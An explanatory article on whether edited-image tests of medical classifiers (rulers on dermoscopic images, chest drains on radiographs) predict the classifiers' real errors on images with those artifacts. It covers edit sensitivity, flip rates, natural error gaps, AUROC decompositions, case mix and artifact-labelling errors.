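# Do tests on edited images predict a classifier's errors on real images that contain the artifact?

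## What the two tests are and why they can differ

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient and returns a score for a disease, usually between 0 and 1. Most are neural networks trained on thousands of images that already carry a diagnosis. Much of the research on their errors concerns dermoscopic images and chest radiographs. Dermoscopic images are magnified photographs of the skin, which dermatologists use to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Chest radiographs are chest X-rays, which radiologists use to diagnose many conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall.

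Both kinds of image often contain artifacts, which are objects or marks that are not signs of disease. A dermatologist may lay a ruler beside a mole to record its size. A radiograph of a patient with a pneumothorax may show a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Other artifacts include ink, plasters, dark corners and pacemakers. If an artifact was more common in training images that showed the disease, a classifier can learn to use it as evidence of the disease. The artifact is then called a shortcut.

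Researchers look for shortcuts in two ways. They edit the artifact into or out of an image and record how much the classifier's score changes, or they collect real images that already contain the artifact and count the classifier's errors on them. No published paper seems to focus mainly on whether the first result predicts the second. Most of the evidence comes from papers that report both results but have another purpose, often to introduce a new editing or training method.

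### How a ruler or a drain becomes a shortcut

Doctors tend to add a ruler or other size reference to the image once they believe a lesion is cancerous. *Interpretations are useful* (2019), a paper on training networks to ignore features that people know to be irrelevant, gives very rough figures for a public collection of skin images, where 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones contained a size reference. On those figures, the presence of a size reference multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.6, and the networks in the study learned to use it as a cue.

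The drain is more closely linked to the diagnosis, because doctors insert it to treat a pneumothorax that has already been found. The example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of a classifier on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one.

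Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its error on the training images, so the network can use any visible feature that helps, including such a cue. A plastic drain is often easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe the process in terms of probability. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of patients with and without pneumothorax, and that 75% of the first group and 25% of the second have a drain. Then 75% of the images with a drain show a pneumothorax, against 25% of the images without one. A classifier whose scores match those frequencies has to start from a higher probability when a drain is present. Its scores will be right on average for the data it was trained on and wrong wherever the link between drains and pneumothorax is weaker. Newer systems often put a small classifier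 on top of a foundation model, a large network already trained by someone else on a broad range of images. Kina and Petersen see no reason for these systems to behave differently, because the small classifier will use the drain if it is detectable and correlated with the label.

### Why ordinary test accuracy misses it

Developers usually test a classifier on images that they held back from the collection used for training. Chest drains appear alongside pneumothorax in those images just as they did in training, so a classifier that relies on the drain as a shortcut is still mostly right.

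The problem becomes visible when the images are sorted by whether the presence of a drain matches the presence of a pneumothorax. Aligned images have both or neither. Conflicting images have only one, either a pneumothorax that has not been drained yet or a drain in a patient without a pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen trained a standard network on CheXpert, another public collection of chest radiographs, with the 75% link described above, and tested it on the two kinds separately. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The network reached 0.995 on aligned images and 0.226 on conflicting ones, which means that a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax outscored a patient with an undrained pneumothorax about 77% of the time. There were only 100 test images,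 but ten training runs gave nearly the same figures.

The network had also learned to detect real signs of the disease, but the drain had been outweighing them. When Kina and Petersen rescaled the network's scores separately for images with and without drains, AUROC rose to 0.73 on the conflicting images and fell to 0.73 on the aligned ones.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) show in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that an ordinary test set can hide this. They trained classifiers on sets in which every diseased image contained the artifact. AUROC was 0.98 for all three medical examples on test images with the same link, but when artifact and disease were unrelated in the test images, it was 0.70 for rulers and skin cancer, 0.65 for drains and pneumothorax, and 0.58 for pacemakers and enlarged hearts.

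A balanced test set of that kind would settle the matter, but it needs plenty of conflicting images, and a strong link between artifact and disease makes those scarce. Hence the appeal of editing. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs at ten strengths of an artificial link between the fluid and the direction of the X-ray beam, which is a shortcut without being an object in the picture. They then edited test images so that the beam seemed to come from the other side. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no link to 47% with the strongest, while AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout. (The 11% is worth remembering: predictions can move under an edit even when the training data gave the classifier no shortcut to learn.)

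A classifier's overall score may hide poor performance on the images that matter most for patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains are used to treat pneumothorax, so the classifier did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually benign.

### The two tests, on a ruler and a mole

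The developers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the program flags every image that scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy images that it flags. Medical papers tend to report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

A classifier might give a photograph of a harmless mole without a ruler a score of 0.2, then give it 0.6 after someone pastes a ruler along the lower edge and leaves the rest of the picture alone. The two pictures are an edited pair, meaning an image and a copy in which only the artifact was meant to change. The 0.4 change in score is the edit sensitivity for that pair. Over many pairs, researchers report either the average change or the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the predicted class changes, as it does here.

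An insertion test adds an artifact, such as a ruler, to an image without one and measures how the classifier's score changes. A removal test measures the change after erasing the artifact from an image that has it. The two effects can differ a good deal because the tests start from different images. In Weng and colleagues' most biased drain classifier, adding a drain changed the average score by 0.22, while removing one changed it by 0.04.

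The other test uses only unedited photographs. Someone searches an archive for photographs in which a dermatologist placed a ruler, and these form the natural artifact group. The test compares the classifier's error rate on this group with its error rate on real photographs without rulers, one true class at a time, so that harmless moles are compared with harmless moles. If the classifier flags 30 of 100 harmless moles with rulers and 12 of 100 without, the natural error gap is 18 percentage points. A single image is of little use in this test. If a harmless mole with a real ruler scores 0.6, the classifier has made an error, but nobody knows what the same mole would have scored without the ruler.

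In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) ran the edit test on a melanoma classifier already on the market. They superimposed the scale bars of six manufacturers on images of 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the classifier wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 moles, a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars lowered specificity to between 43.9% and 0%, and with the worst of them the classifier flagged every mole as a melanoma. No bar significantly changed sensitivity.

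AUROC fell significantly for only two bars. This is expected if a bar raises the scores of moles and melanomas together, because moles can then cross the threshold without the ranking changing. Clinics use the threshold, so a study that reports only AUROC can miss most of the harm.

Tests on real images have the same limitation. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a network already trained on both radiographs and report text. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among images with drains and 0.812 among images without. In the first group, the images without pneumothorax also had drains, so if drains shifted every score equally, the AUROC would not change. The small gap between the two AUROCs is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores drains.

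### What each test controls and what it leaves open

The strength of the edit test is that the patient, mole, camera and lighting stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the edit. But the network may not treat a pasted ruler like a real one. A pasted object may have edges that are too sharp, or lie where no dermatologist would put it, and the network may respond to those flaws or fail to respond as it would to a real object. A check in the Winkler study offers some reassurance about rulers, as it found no statistically significant difference between superimposed rulers and real ones. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) cite this check to justify making their own test set by pasting rulers onto plain lesion images.

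Drains are harder to remove because the tube runs across ribs and lung, so the edit has to invent whatever lay behind it. Researchers do this with generative models, which are networks that redraw part of the image. Weng and colleagues warn that such a model may itself have learned that drains and disease go together, and so may alter signs of the disease along with the drain. To limit this, they used only diseased images to train the part of their system that recognises artifacts, and they confined the changes to a small region. An edit can also fail. When Xing and colleagues edited medical devices into or out of radiographs, a separate classifier detected the intended change in only 73% of cases.

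Even with a flawless edit, the edited-image test measures how much a classifier's score changes, and that change may not cause an error. A harmless mole whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 is still classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5, while one that starts at 0.48 needs only a small increase to be misclassified. Two classifiers with the same average edit sensitivity can therefore produce very different numbers of false alarms, depending on how many harmless moles score just below the threshold.

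Tests on real images measure real errors on images with genuine artifacts, at least where the labels are right. (Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images from the NIH collection by eye and found drains in three that an automatic label had recorded as having none.) But the patients with the artifact in their images also differ from those without it. Dermatologists use a ruler when a mole worries them, and worrying moles may be hard for a classifier with or without a ruler in the picture. The case mix is all such differences besides the artifact, including severity, hospital and camera.

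Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, removed part of the problem by using the same 300 radiographs without pneumothorax in every comparison and changing only the pneumothorax cases. AUROC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains and 0.77 when none did. A shortcut would produce that gap, but so would doctors tending to drain larger pneumothoraces, if those are also easier to see. Weng and colleagues note that comparing groups of real images can suggest a shortcut but cannot confirm one. Artifacts also occur together. If radiographs with pacemakers usually carry a certain text marker, you can't tell from the error counts which of the two the classifier is using.

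The difference between the two tests matters most to a team that has tried to fix its classifier. A common remedy is to add edited images to the training data so that the artifact is no longer correlated with the disease. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool for editing real chest radiographs to expose shortcuts and retrain classifiers. Xing and colleagues found that retraining on edited copies kept the rate of changed predictions close to what it was without any bias. If a team does the same with pasted rulers and the flip rate on its edited pairs drops from 30% to 3%, it still has to decide whether to expect fewer false alarms in a clinic where dermatologists use real rulers. The network may have learned to ignore pasted rulers but not real ones. Even if it ignores both, it will still raise any false alarms that the moles themselves caused.

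## Which numbers from the two tests can be compared

A flip rate of 3% can't be compared directly with a natural error gap of 18 percentage points, because a flip can correct an error as well as cause one. To find out whether one test predicts the other, researchers need measures that would be equal if the edits were perfect and the patients with and without the artifact were otherwise alike.

### Measures of an edit

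Write s(x) for the classifier's score on an image x. If x has no artifact, x⁺ is the copy with the artifact edited in. If x has the artifact, x⁻ is the copy with it edited out. Within one true class, such as harmless moles:

- insertion effect = average of s(x⁺) − s(x), over real images without the artifact
- removal effect = average of s(x) − s(x⁻), over real images with the artifact

Both tests subtract the score without the artifact from the score with it, so a positive number always means that the artifact raises the score. Weng and colleagues instead subtract the edited score from the original, whether they insert or remove the artifact, so a drain that raises the score when inserted gets a negative number. With their convention, insertions and removals cancel in the average when a set of images includes both.

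Many papers avoid the problem by ignoring the sign:

- mean absolute score change = average of |s(edited) − s(original)|, over all pairs

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile detector on artificial faces that they created and edited with a generative model. They preferred the signed average change in score because the unsigned average is less informative about systematic bias. Any disturbance can raise scores for some images and lower them for others, and the unsigned average counts changes in both directions. For example, Weng and colleagues trained one classifier to detect enlarged hearts on data in which half of the diseased images and half of the others had a pacemaker, so there was no shortcut to learn. Adding or removing pacemakers still changed its scores by an unsigned average of 0.12,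 but the signed averages were only 0.01 and 0.02 in size.

A control edit gives some idea of the background rate of changed predictions. Xing and colleagues also scored copies of their radiographs that they had only mirrored, slightly distorted or changed in tone. As the artificial link in the training data grew stronger, the rate of changed predictions stayed steady on these copies but rose on the properly edited ones.

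With a threshold t, the change in score becomes a change in decision:

- flip rate = share of pairs in which exactly one of the two scores is at or above t
- net flip rate = share of pairs flagged only with the artifact − share flagged only without it

Suppose inserting a ruler into 100 pictures of harmless moles creates 12 false alarms and removes 5. The flip rate is 17%, but the false-positive rate rises by only 7 percentage points, which is the net flip rate. The net flip rate is the number to compare with errors on real images.

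### Measures on real images

Four measures need no editing:

- natural score gap = average score with the artifact − average score without it, within one true class
- natural error gap = error rate with the artifact − error rate without it, within one true class
- AUROC gap = AUROC among images with the artifact − AUROC among images without it
- AUROC drop = AUROC on a test set with the training link − AUROC on a balanced test set

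The error rate is the false-positive rate for healthy images and the false-negative rate, the share that the classifier fails to flag, for diseased images. An artifact that raises scores should therefore produce a positive error gap among healthy images and a negative one among diseased images. A test set is balanced if the artifact is equally common in both classes. In the examples below, half of the images in each class have it.

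### The natural gap is the artifact's effect plus case mix

Imagine that the dermatologist had photographed the same mole a moment earlier, before laying down the ruler. Call that picture x°. Nobody has it, but the classifier would have given it some score. For harmless moles, the natural score gap is the average of s(x) over moles with rulers minus the average of s(x) over moles without. Subtracting the average of s(x°) and adding it back changes nothing, and splits the gap in two:

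natural score gap = [average s(x) − average s(x°), both over moles with rulers] + [average s(x°) over moles with rulers − average s(x) over moles without rulers]

The first bracket is the effect of the ruler on the pictures that contain one. The second is the case-mix term, the difference that would remain between the two groups of moles if no picture had a ruler. So, within one true class:

**natural gap = effect of the artifact on the images that carry it + case-mix term**

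Suppose the classifier's average score is 0.40 for harmless moles photographed with rulers and 0.25 for those photographed without, a gap of 0.15. If the first group would have averaged 0.32 without the rulers, the rulers account for 0.08 of the gap and differences between the two groups of moles account for the other 0.07.

The gap can also be split by starting from the moles without rulers. If adding a ruler would raise their average from 0.25 to 0.31, the insertion effect is 0.06, and the remaining 0.09 is the difference between the two groups when every picture has a ruler. An insertion effect of 0.06 and a removal effect of 0.08 can both be correct because they apply to different moles, and each has its own case-mix term.

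The identity holds for any kind of classifier. It also holds for errors if we replace each score with 1 when the classifier flags the image and 0 when it does not. The natural error gap among harmless moles then equals the net flip rate from a perfect removal plus a case-mix term in percentage points.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, proved a more detailed version for unequal error rates between groups of people. They also use an extreme example to show that the gap alone cannot identify its cause. Suppose that race, prior convictions and some other background feature always coincide in a set of criminal defendants. Three classifiers that each use a different one of these features will all have a gap in false-positive rates of 1, the largest possible. If dermatologists laid rulers beside every large mole and no small ones, a classifier that looked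 only at rulers and one that looked only at size could likewise have identical natural error gaps. Erasing the rulers would distinguish the two classifiers, because only the first would change its predictions.

### When the removal effect equals the natural gap

An actual edit produces x⁻, which may not score the same as x°. That adds a third term:

natural score gap = measured removal effect + edit error + case-mix term

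Here the edit error is the average of s(x⁻) − s(x°). The measured removal effect equals the natural gap if the edit matches a real absence, so that the edit error is zero, and if the two groups do not otherwise differ in ways that affect the score, so that the case-mix term is zero. (They can also be equal because the two errors happen to cancel, which is no comfort when the classifier moves to another hospital.)

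A drain lets the lung re-expand, so a patient who never had one would look different in more than the missing tube. The picture x° shows the same chest at the same moment with no tube visible, but with the lung still re-expanded. The re-expansion therefore belongs to the case mix. Zhang and Bareinboim use one term for effects of this kind and another for differences that the attribute did not cause.

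Edit error is hard to measure because x° does not exist. Denton and colleagues noticed that adding heavy make-up to a face often changed the hair as well, so a change in the smile score might have come from the hair. Xing and colleagues check edits indirectly. They test whether an edit that should change nothing returns the same image, whether undoing an edit restores the original, and whether a separate classifier recognises the intended change. When they edited one set of radiographs to add or remove fluid around the lungs, the success rate on this last check ranged from 32% to 47%, depending on which of six public classifiers they used.

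The case-mix condition is easy to assume without noticing. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers cases where the disease causes the image's appearance, as in a radiograph, and assumes that only the disease label connects the artifact with the rest of the image. It proves that if changing the artifact never changes a classifier's score, then the scores within each true class have the same distribution with and without the artifact, so there is no natural gap. Severity breaks the assumption about the label, because a worrying mole both looks different and prompts the dermatologist to use a ruler.

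A classifier can also react to the artifact and still have no natural gap, as Veitch and colleagues point out. Rulers might raise the scores of some harmless moles and lower those of others, so that the changes cancel out. Or they might raise every score by 0.08 in a group of moles that would otherwise have scored 0.08 lower than moles without rulers.

Nor does better training remove case mix. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider what they call presentation shift, where people with the same diagnosis look different in different groups. Even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates there. They suggest weighting the cases so that the groups have the same mix before comparing them. In the ruler example, each image without a ruler would get the weight

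(share of ruler images with that severity) ÷ (share of images without rulers with that severity)

If 60% of the harmless moles with rulers look worrying, against 20% of those without, the moles without rulers can be weighted to match by giving each worrying one a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 0.5. Both groups then have the same mix of severity, so the weighted gap can be compared with the removal effect. Weighting the ruler images to match those without rulers gives the gap to compare with the insertion effect. Both weightings correct only for recorded differences.

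### An invented classifier with a strong shortcut

An example classifier with exactly known score distributions makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its scores are raw outputs, which can take any value, rather than probabilities between 0 and 1. Without the artifact, healthy images' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and diseased images' scores follow N(1.5,1). The artifact adds 1.5 to every image's score. There is no case mix, and the edits are perfect. The table gives error rates for a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the two means without the artifact, and for a higher threshold used later.

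| Images | Scores | Error rate, threshold 0.75 | Error rate, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no artifact | N(0,1) | 23% | 7% |
| Healthy, artifact | N(1.5,1) | 77% | 50% |
| Diseased, no artifact | N(1.5,1) | 23% | 50% |
| Diseased, artifact | N(3,1) | 1% | 7% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the artifact raises the false-positive rate from about 23% to 77%, a natural error gap of 55 points (from unrounded figures). Inserting the artifact into healthy images without it flips the prediction for 55% of them, always towards disease. The two tests agree exactly, as they should when both conditions hold. At a threshold of 1.5, the gap is 43 points for the same classifier and artifact, so an edit test and a count of real errors can be compared only at the same threshold.

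The results change if there is also a difference in case mix, so that healthy patients with the artifact would score 0.5 higher even without it. Their false-positive rate is then 89% at the lower threshold, and erasing the artifact lowers it to 40%. The natural gap is 67 points, with 49 due to the artifact as measured by removal and 17 due to case mix (the parts are rounded). Inserting the artifact into the other healthy images still raises their false-positive rate by 55 points. The artifact adds 1.5 to every score, but insertion and removal give different net flip rates because the two groups start at different distances from the threshold.

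The same change in raw score moves a probability less when the probability is already near 1. Under the usual logistic conversion, adding 1.5 to the raw score raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.82, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.99. If removing the artifact barely changes the probability for images that already score near 1, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the artifact.

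### Why the AUROC gap can miss it

When two normal distributions have standard deviation 1 and means d apart, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Among images without the artifact, d is 1.5 and AUROC is 0.86. Among images with it, the means are 1.5 and 3, so d and AUROC are the same. The AUROC gap is zero even though the artifact causes a false alarm for more than half of the healthy patients whose images contain it.

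The reason is that each of those AUROCs compares images that are alike in having or lacking the artifact. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show that the overall AUROC is a weighted average of comparisons within groups and comparisons across them, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out the formula for two groups. Let p be the share of diseased images with the artifact, and q the share of healthy images with it. Then:

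AUROC = p·q × AUROC(both with) + (1−p)(1−q) × AUROC(both without) + p(1−q) × AUROC(aligned) + (1−p)q × AUROC(conflicting)

The aligned term compares diseased images that have the artifact with healthy images that lack it. In the invented example it is 0.98. The conflicting term compares diseased images that lack the artifact with healthy images that have it. Scores in both of these groups follow N(1.5,1), so the conflicting term is 0.50, which is chance level.

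In a balanced test set, p and q are both one half, each of the four terms has a weight of one quarter, and AUROC is 0.80. If 75% of diseased images and 25% of healthy ones have the artifact, AUROC is 0.91. The drop of 0.11 shows the shortcut that the AUROC gap did not, but its size depends on the test set as well as the classifier. If every diseased image and no healthy one had the artifact, the same classifier would score 0.98, and the drop would be 0.18. The drop is also limited because half of the comparisons in the balanced set are between images that both have the artifact or both lack it. Even if the artifact added 100 to the score of every image that has it, the balanced AUROC would fall only to 0.68.

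This also happens in real data. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data about US criminal defendants and found similar AUROCs among black defendants (0.74) and white ones (0.70). But when the model compared a black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who did, it ranked them correctly only 60% of the time, versus 81% when the races were reversed. In chest radiographs, Xing and colleagues found an AUROC gap of about 0.08 with or without a strong shortcut, but the flip rate rose from 7% without the shortcut to 59% with it.

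*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a program that scores online comments for abuse. Among artificial test sentences containing the word "homosexual", AUROC was 0.98, but abusive sentences without the word scored higher than harmless sentences with it only 43% of the time. Borkan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cross-group AUROCs and a measure within one true class. For healthy images, that measure is the probability that a random image with the artifact scores higher than a random one without it, minus one half. It needs no threshold, and zero would mean no consistent shift. In the invented example it is 0.36.

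### Flipping the artifact in every image

Flipping the artifact in every image of a balanced test set cannot change AUROC, however strong the shortcut. AUROC here is the average of four comparisons between diseased and healthy images, each with a weight of one quarter. The flip removes the artifact from images that have it and adds it to those that don't, so the aligned and conflicting comparisons trade places, as do the other two, and the average stays the same. In the invented example, AUROC stays at 0.80 even though every score moves by 1.5 and, at a threshold of 0.75, the predicted class changes for 38% of images.

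With real classifiers, errors in the edits and the mix of cases can distort the result. For Weng and colleagues' most biased classifiers, AUROC was 0.65 both before and after the flip for drains, but rose from 0.70 to 0.79 for rulers. Such an increase does not show that the shortcut is harmless.

The experiment is informative if it starts with a test set that has the same link between artifact and disease as the training data. When 75% of diseased and 25% of healthy images have the artifact, flipping all of them reverses the link, and AUROC falls from 0.91 to 0.66. Real images with the same reversed link would also give an AUROC of 0.66 if the two conditions hold. Flipping a random half of the images removes the link without reversing it, because half of the images in each class then have the artifact. AUROC then falls from 0.91 to 0.80, and this fall is the edited-image counterpart of the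 AUROC drop.

### Scoring aligned and conflicting images separately

Developers would probably not choose a threshold of 0.75 for this classifier. If they tuned it on equal numbers of diseased and healthy images with the 75% link, a threshold of 1.5 would give the fewest errors. At 1.5, the classifier is wrong on 7% of aligned images and 50% of conflicting ones. A classifier that detected the disease equally well but had no shortcut would be wrong on 23% of both. Because the shortcut lowers errors on aligned images and raises them on conflicting ones, the overall error rate depends on the proportion of each. On a test set with the training link, three quarters of the images are aligned and the error rate is 17.5%, which is lower than the 23% without the shortcut. On a set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, it is 28%.

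Error rates need to be calculated separately for healthy and diseased patients, as well as for images with and without the artifact. In the balanced set, the error rate on images with the artifact is 50% for healthy patients and 7% for diseased patients. On images without it, the rates are 7% for healthy patients and 50% for diseased patients. When the two classes are combined, the error rate is 28% both with and without the artifact, so the difference is zero.

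Denton and colleagues' smile detector showed a milder version of this pattern on real, unedited faces. It was slightly more accurate on faces with heavy make-up (90.2%) than on the others (88.7%). With heavy make-up, it wrongly detected smiles on 19.0% of unsmiling faces, compared with 12.3% for the others, but missed only 4.1% of real smiles, compared with 9.8%. A shift in scores would move the two error rates in opposite directions like this, although case mix could too. Both error rates were lower for faces labelled as young, which looks more like the effect of easier pictures than of a shift in scores.

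Results on edited images need the same separation. Inserting the artifact into a healthy image turns an aligned image into a conflicting one, and inserting it into a diseased image does the reverse. At a threshold of 1.5, insertion flips 43% of the healthy images from right to wrong and 43% of the diseased images from wrong to right, so the pooled flip rate is 43% but the pooled error rate does not change. Weng and colleagues mention as an advantage that their edit test needs no diagnosis for new images. That helps when a hospital only wants to know whether the classifier reacts to drains, but without diagnoses nobody can tell the harmful flips from the helpful ones or compare them with a natural error gap.

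### Which measures go together

The two numbers in each pair below should be equal, apart from sign where noted, when the edit matches a real absence or presence of the artifact and both tests have the same case mix. All comparisons use the same classifier, and those that count decisions also use the same threshold.

| Edit measure | Natural measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect in one true class | Natural score gap in that class | Weight images without the artifact to match those with it |
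| Insertion effect in one true class | Natural score gap in that class | Weight images with the artifact to match those without it |
| Net flip rate among healthy images | Natural error gap among healthy images | Match the case mix as for removal or insertion |
| Net flip rate among diseased images | Natural error gap among diseased images, with the sign reversed | A higher score means fewer errors here |
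| Change in AUROC after inserting the artifact into every image that lacks it | AUROC gap | Both can be zero when the shortcut is strong |
| Fall in AUROC after flipping a random half of a test set with the training link | AUROC drop | Depends on the strength of the link in the test set |
| Fall in AUROC after flipping all of a test set with the training link | Fall in AUROC from real images with the training link to real images with the link reversed | The two links must be equally strong |
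| Mean absolute score change | None | Includes changes that have no consistent direction |
| Flip rate, both directions together | None | Sets an upper limit on the size of the net flip rate |
| Change in AUROC after flipping all of a balanced test set | None | Can be zero however strong the shortcut |

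## Choosing real images with artifacts and matching the edits to them

To measure a natural error gap, researchers have to know which real images contain the artifact. Public collections include diagnoses but rarely label rulers or drains, so other teams have added those labels later, by eye or with a neural network. How they defined and searched for each artifact determines which images are in the natural artifact group, and therefore which edits are comparable with it.

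### Labels for rulers, ink and dark corners

Most labels for artifacts in dermoscopic images cover the ISIC Archive, a large public collection used in a series of research competitions. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) inspected by hand 2,594 images from the 2018 competition and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. They recorded seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, rulers, ink, patches on the skin, and the borders and bubbles of the gel dermatologists use under the lens.

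None of the seven had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that networks may add up several weak cues or, as they think more likely, rely on differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see in the picture. If they are right, those differences belong to the case mix, and erasing a ruler doesn't remove them.

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for removing a feature from a network's internal representation, lists these hand labels by diagnosis. Its training and test counts add up to 1,283 images with rulers, or 49% of the 2,594.

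Two sets of labels for the 25,331 images in the 2019 competition differ widely in how many rulers they mark. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) counts 260 rulers in the labels from *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025). *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,445 in the same images, about 13 times as many.

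| Labels | Images | Rulers | Dark borders | Ink | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bissoto and colleagues, 2018 images | 2,594 | 1,283 (49%) | 959 (37%), "dark corners" | 442 (17%) | 187 (7%) |
| Rane and colleagues, 2019 images | 25,331 | 260 (1%) | 795 (3%), "microscope" | not given | 184 (0.7%) |
| Wegley and colleagues, 2019 images | 25,331 | 3,445 (14%) | 9,187 (36%), "vignetting" | 621 (2%) | not given |

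The 2018 and 2019 competitions used different selections of images, so some of the difference between the first row and the others may come from the images themselves. The second and third rows describe the same images.

### Why the counts differ

One reason is how each team searched. Pahde and colleagues use a semi-automatic procedure that starts with a few images known to contain a ruler. They find the direction in a trained network's internal activations that best separates these images from others. They then rank the remaining images along that direction, look at the highest-ranked ones, correct the labels and repeat. This saves a lot of work, but they may never look at ruler images that rank low.

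Wegley and colleagues reviewed every image for ink and vignetting and drew a mask, a map of the affected pixels, wherever they found either. For rulers, a network proposed the masks and annotators could correct them. The team counted any straight-edged bar or set of tick marks as a ruler, even a few ticks at the edge of the picture. The paper lists three reviewers for the final audit of the ink masks and two for the vignetting masks, but none for the ruler masks, so the ruler count is probably the least certain of the three.

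The other reason is how the artifact is defined, as dark borders show. The 795 microscope images have a black circle around the lesion, as if seen down a tube, but vignetting also includes faint shadows in the corners. Suppose a classifier reacts only to the black circle, and the circle adds 20 percentage points to its error rate. If all 795 images are among the 9,187 with vignetting, the natural error gap for vignetting is less than 2 points. Each gap is correct for its own group, so an edit that draws a black circle should be compared with the microscope images, and an edit that slightly darkens the corners with the other vignetted images.

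### Labels for chest drains

For chest radiographs, the manual labels mostly cover patients with pneumothorax. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the CheXpert images that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used. They worked independently, discussed their disagreements, discarded the images they could not agree on, and stopped when they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. For the NIH collection, Jiménez-Sánchez's team used the radiologist's labels from the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

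None of that study's test sets includes radiographs with a drain but no pneumothorax. The test sets can therefore show whether the classifier misses more pneumothoraces when there is no drain, but not whether drains cause false alarms.

Two teams trained drain detectors in 2026 to label more images. Kina and Petersen trained theirs on the students' labels and applied it to all the frontal radiographs in CheXpert. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, with a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.94 if half of those images had drains. To reduce labelling errors, they kept only images whose scores would fall in the top or bottom tenth of the scores on a validation set. This should make the labels more accurate than the AUROC suggests, but it also selects drains that a network detects easily. A pneumothorax classifier may react more strongly to those than to a thin tube half hidden behind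 the heart.

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, had an AI coding agent build a detector from NEATX, a public set of drain labels for part of the NIH collection. On held-out NEATX images, the detector had a sensitivity of 100% and an accuracy of 97.1%. That accuracy could mean one error in 35 images, which would be weak evidence, or 29 in 1,000. The team then used the detector to label the whole NIH collection and radiographs from several other sources, and they acknowledge that some of these labels may be wrong.

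Since the detector missed no drains in the test, all its errors were false positives. The agent had set the threshold at 0.05 to avoid missing drains, which is sensible for a first search but risky when assigning final labels. Suppose 2% of radiographs without pneumothorax show a drain, and the detector wrongly marks 3% of the rest. In 1,000 such radiographs, it would mark 20 with a drain and about 29 without one, so most of the radiographs it marked would have no drain.

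Detectors can also perform worse on images from another collection, and a test on the original collection would not show this. Bissoto and colleagues trained a detector for each of their artifacts, and the ruler detector's AUROC was 0.98 on ISIC images but 0.70 on the Atlas.

### What label errors do to the gap

Label errors usually make the natural error gap look smaller, because each group then contains images that belong in the other. The size of the effect depends on two numbers, both measured within one true class:

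- PPV (positive predictive value) = share of images labelled as having the artifact that do have it
- NPV (negative predictive value) = share of images labelled as free of the artifact that are free of it

Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on images that have the artifact and e₀ its error rate on images that don't. If the label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, then:

error rate among images labelled "artifact" = PPV × e₁ + (1 − PPV) × e₀

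error rate among images labelled "no artifact" = (1 − NPV) × e₁ + NPV × e₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

**measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap**

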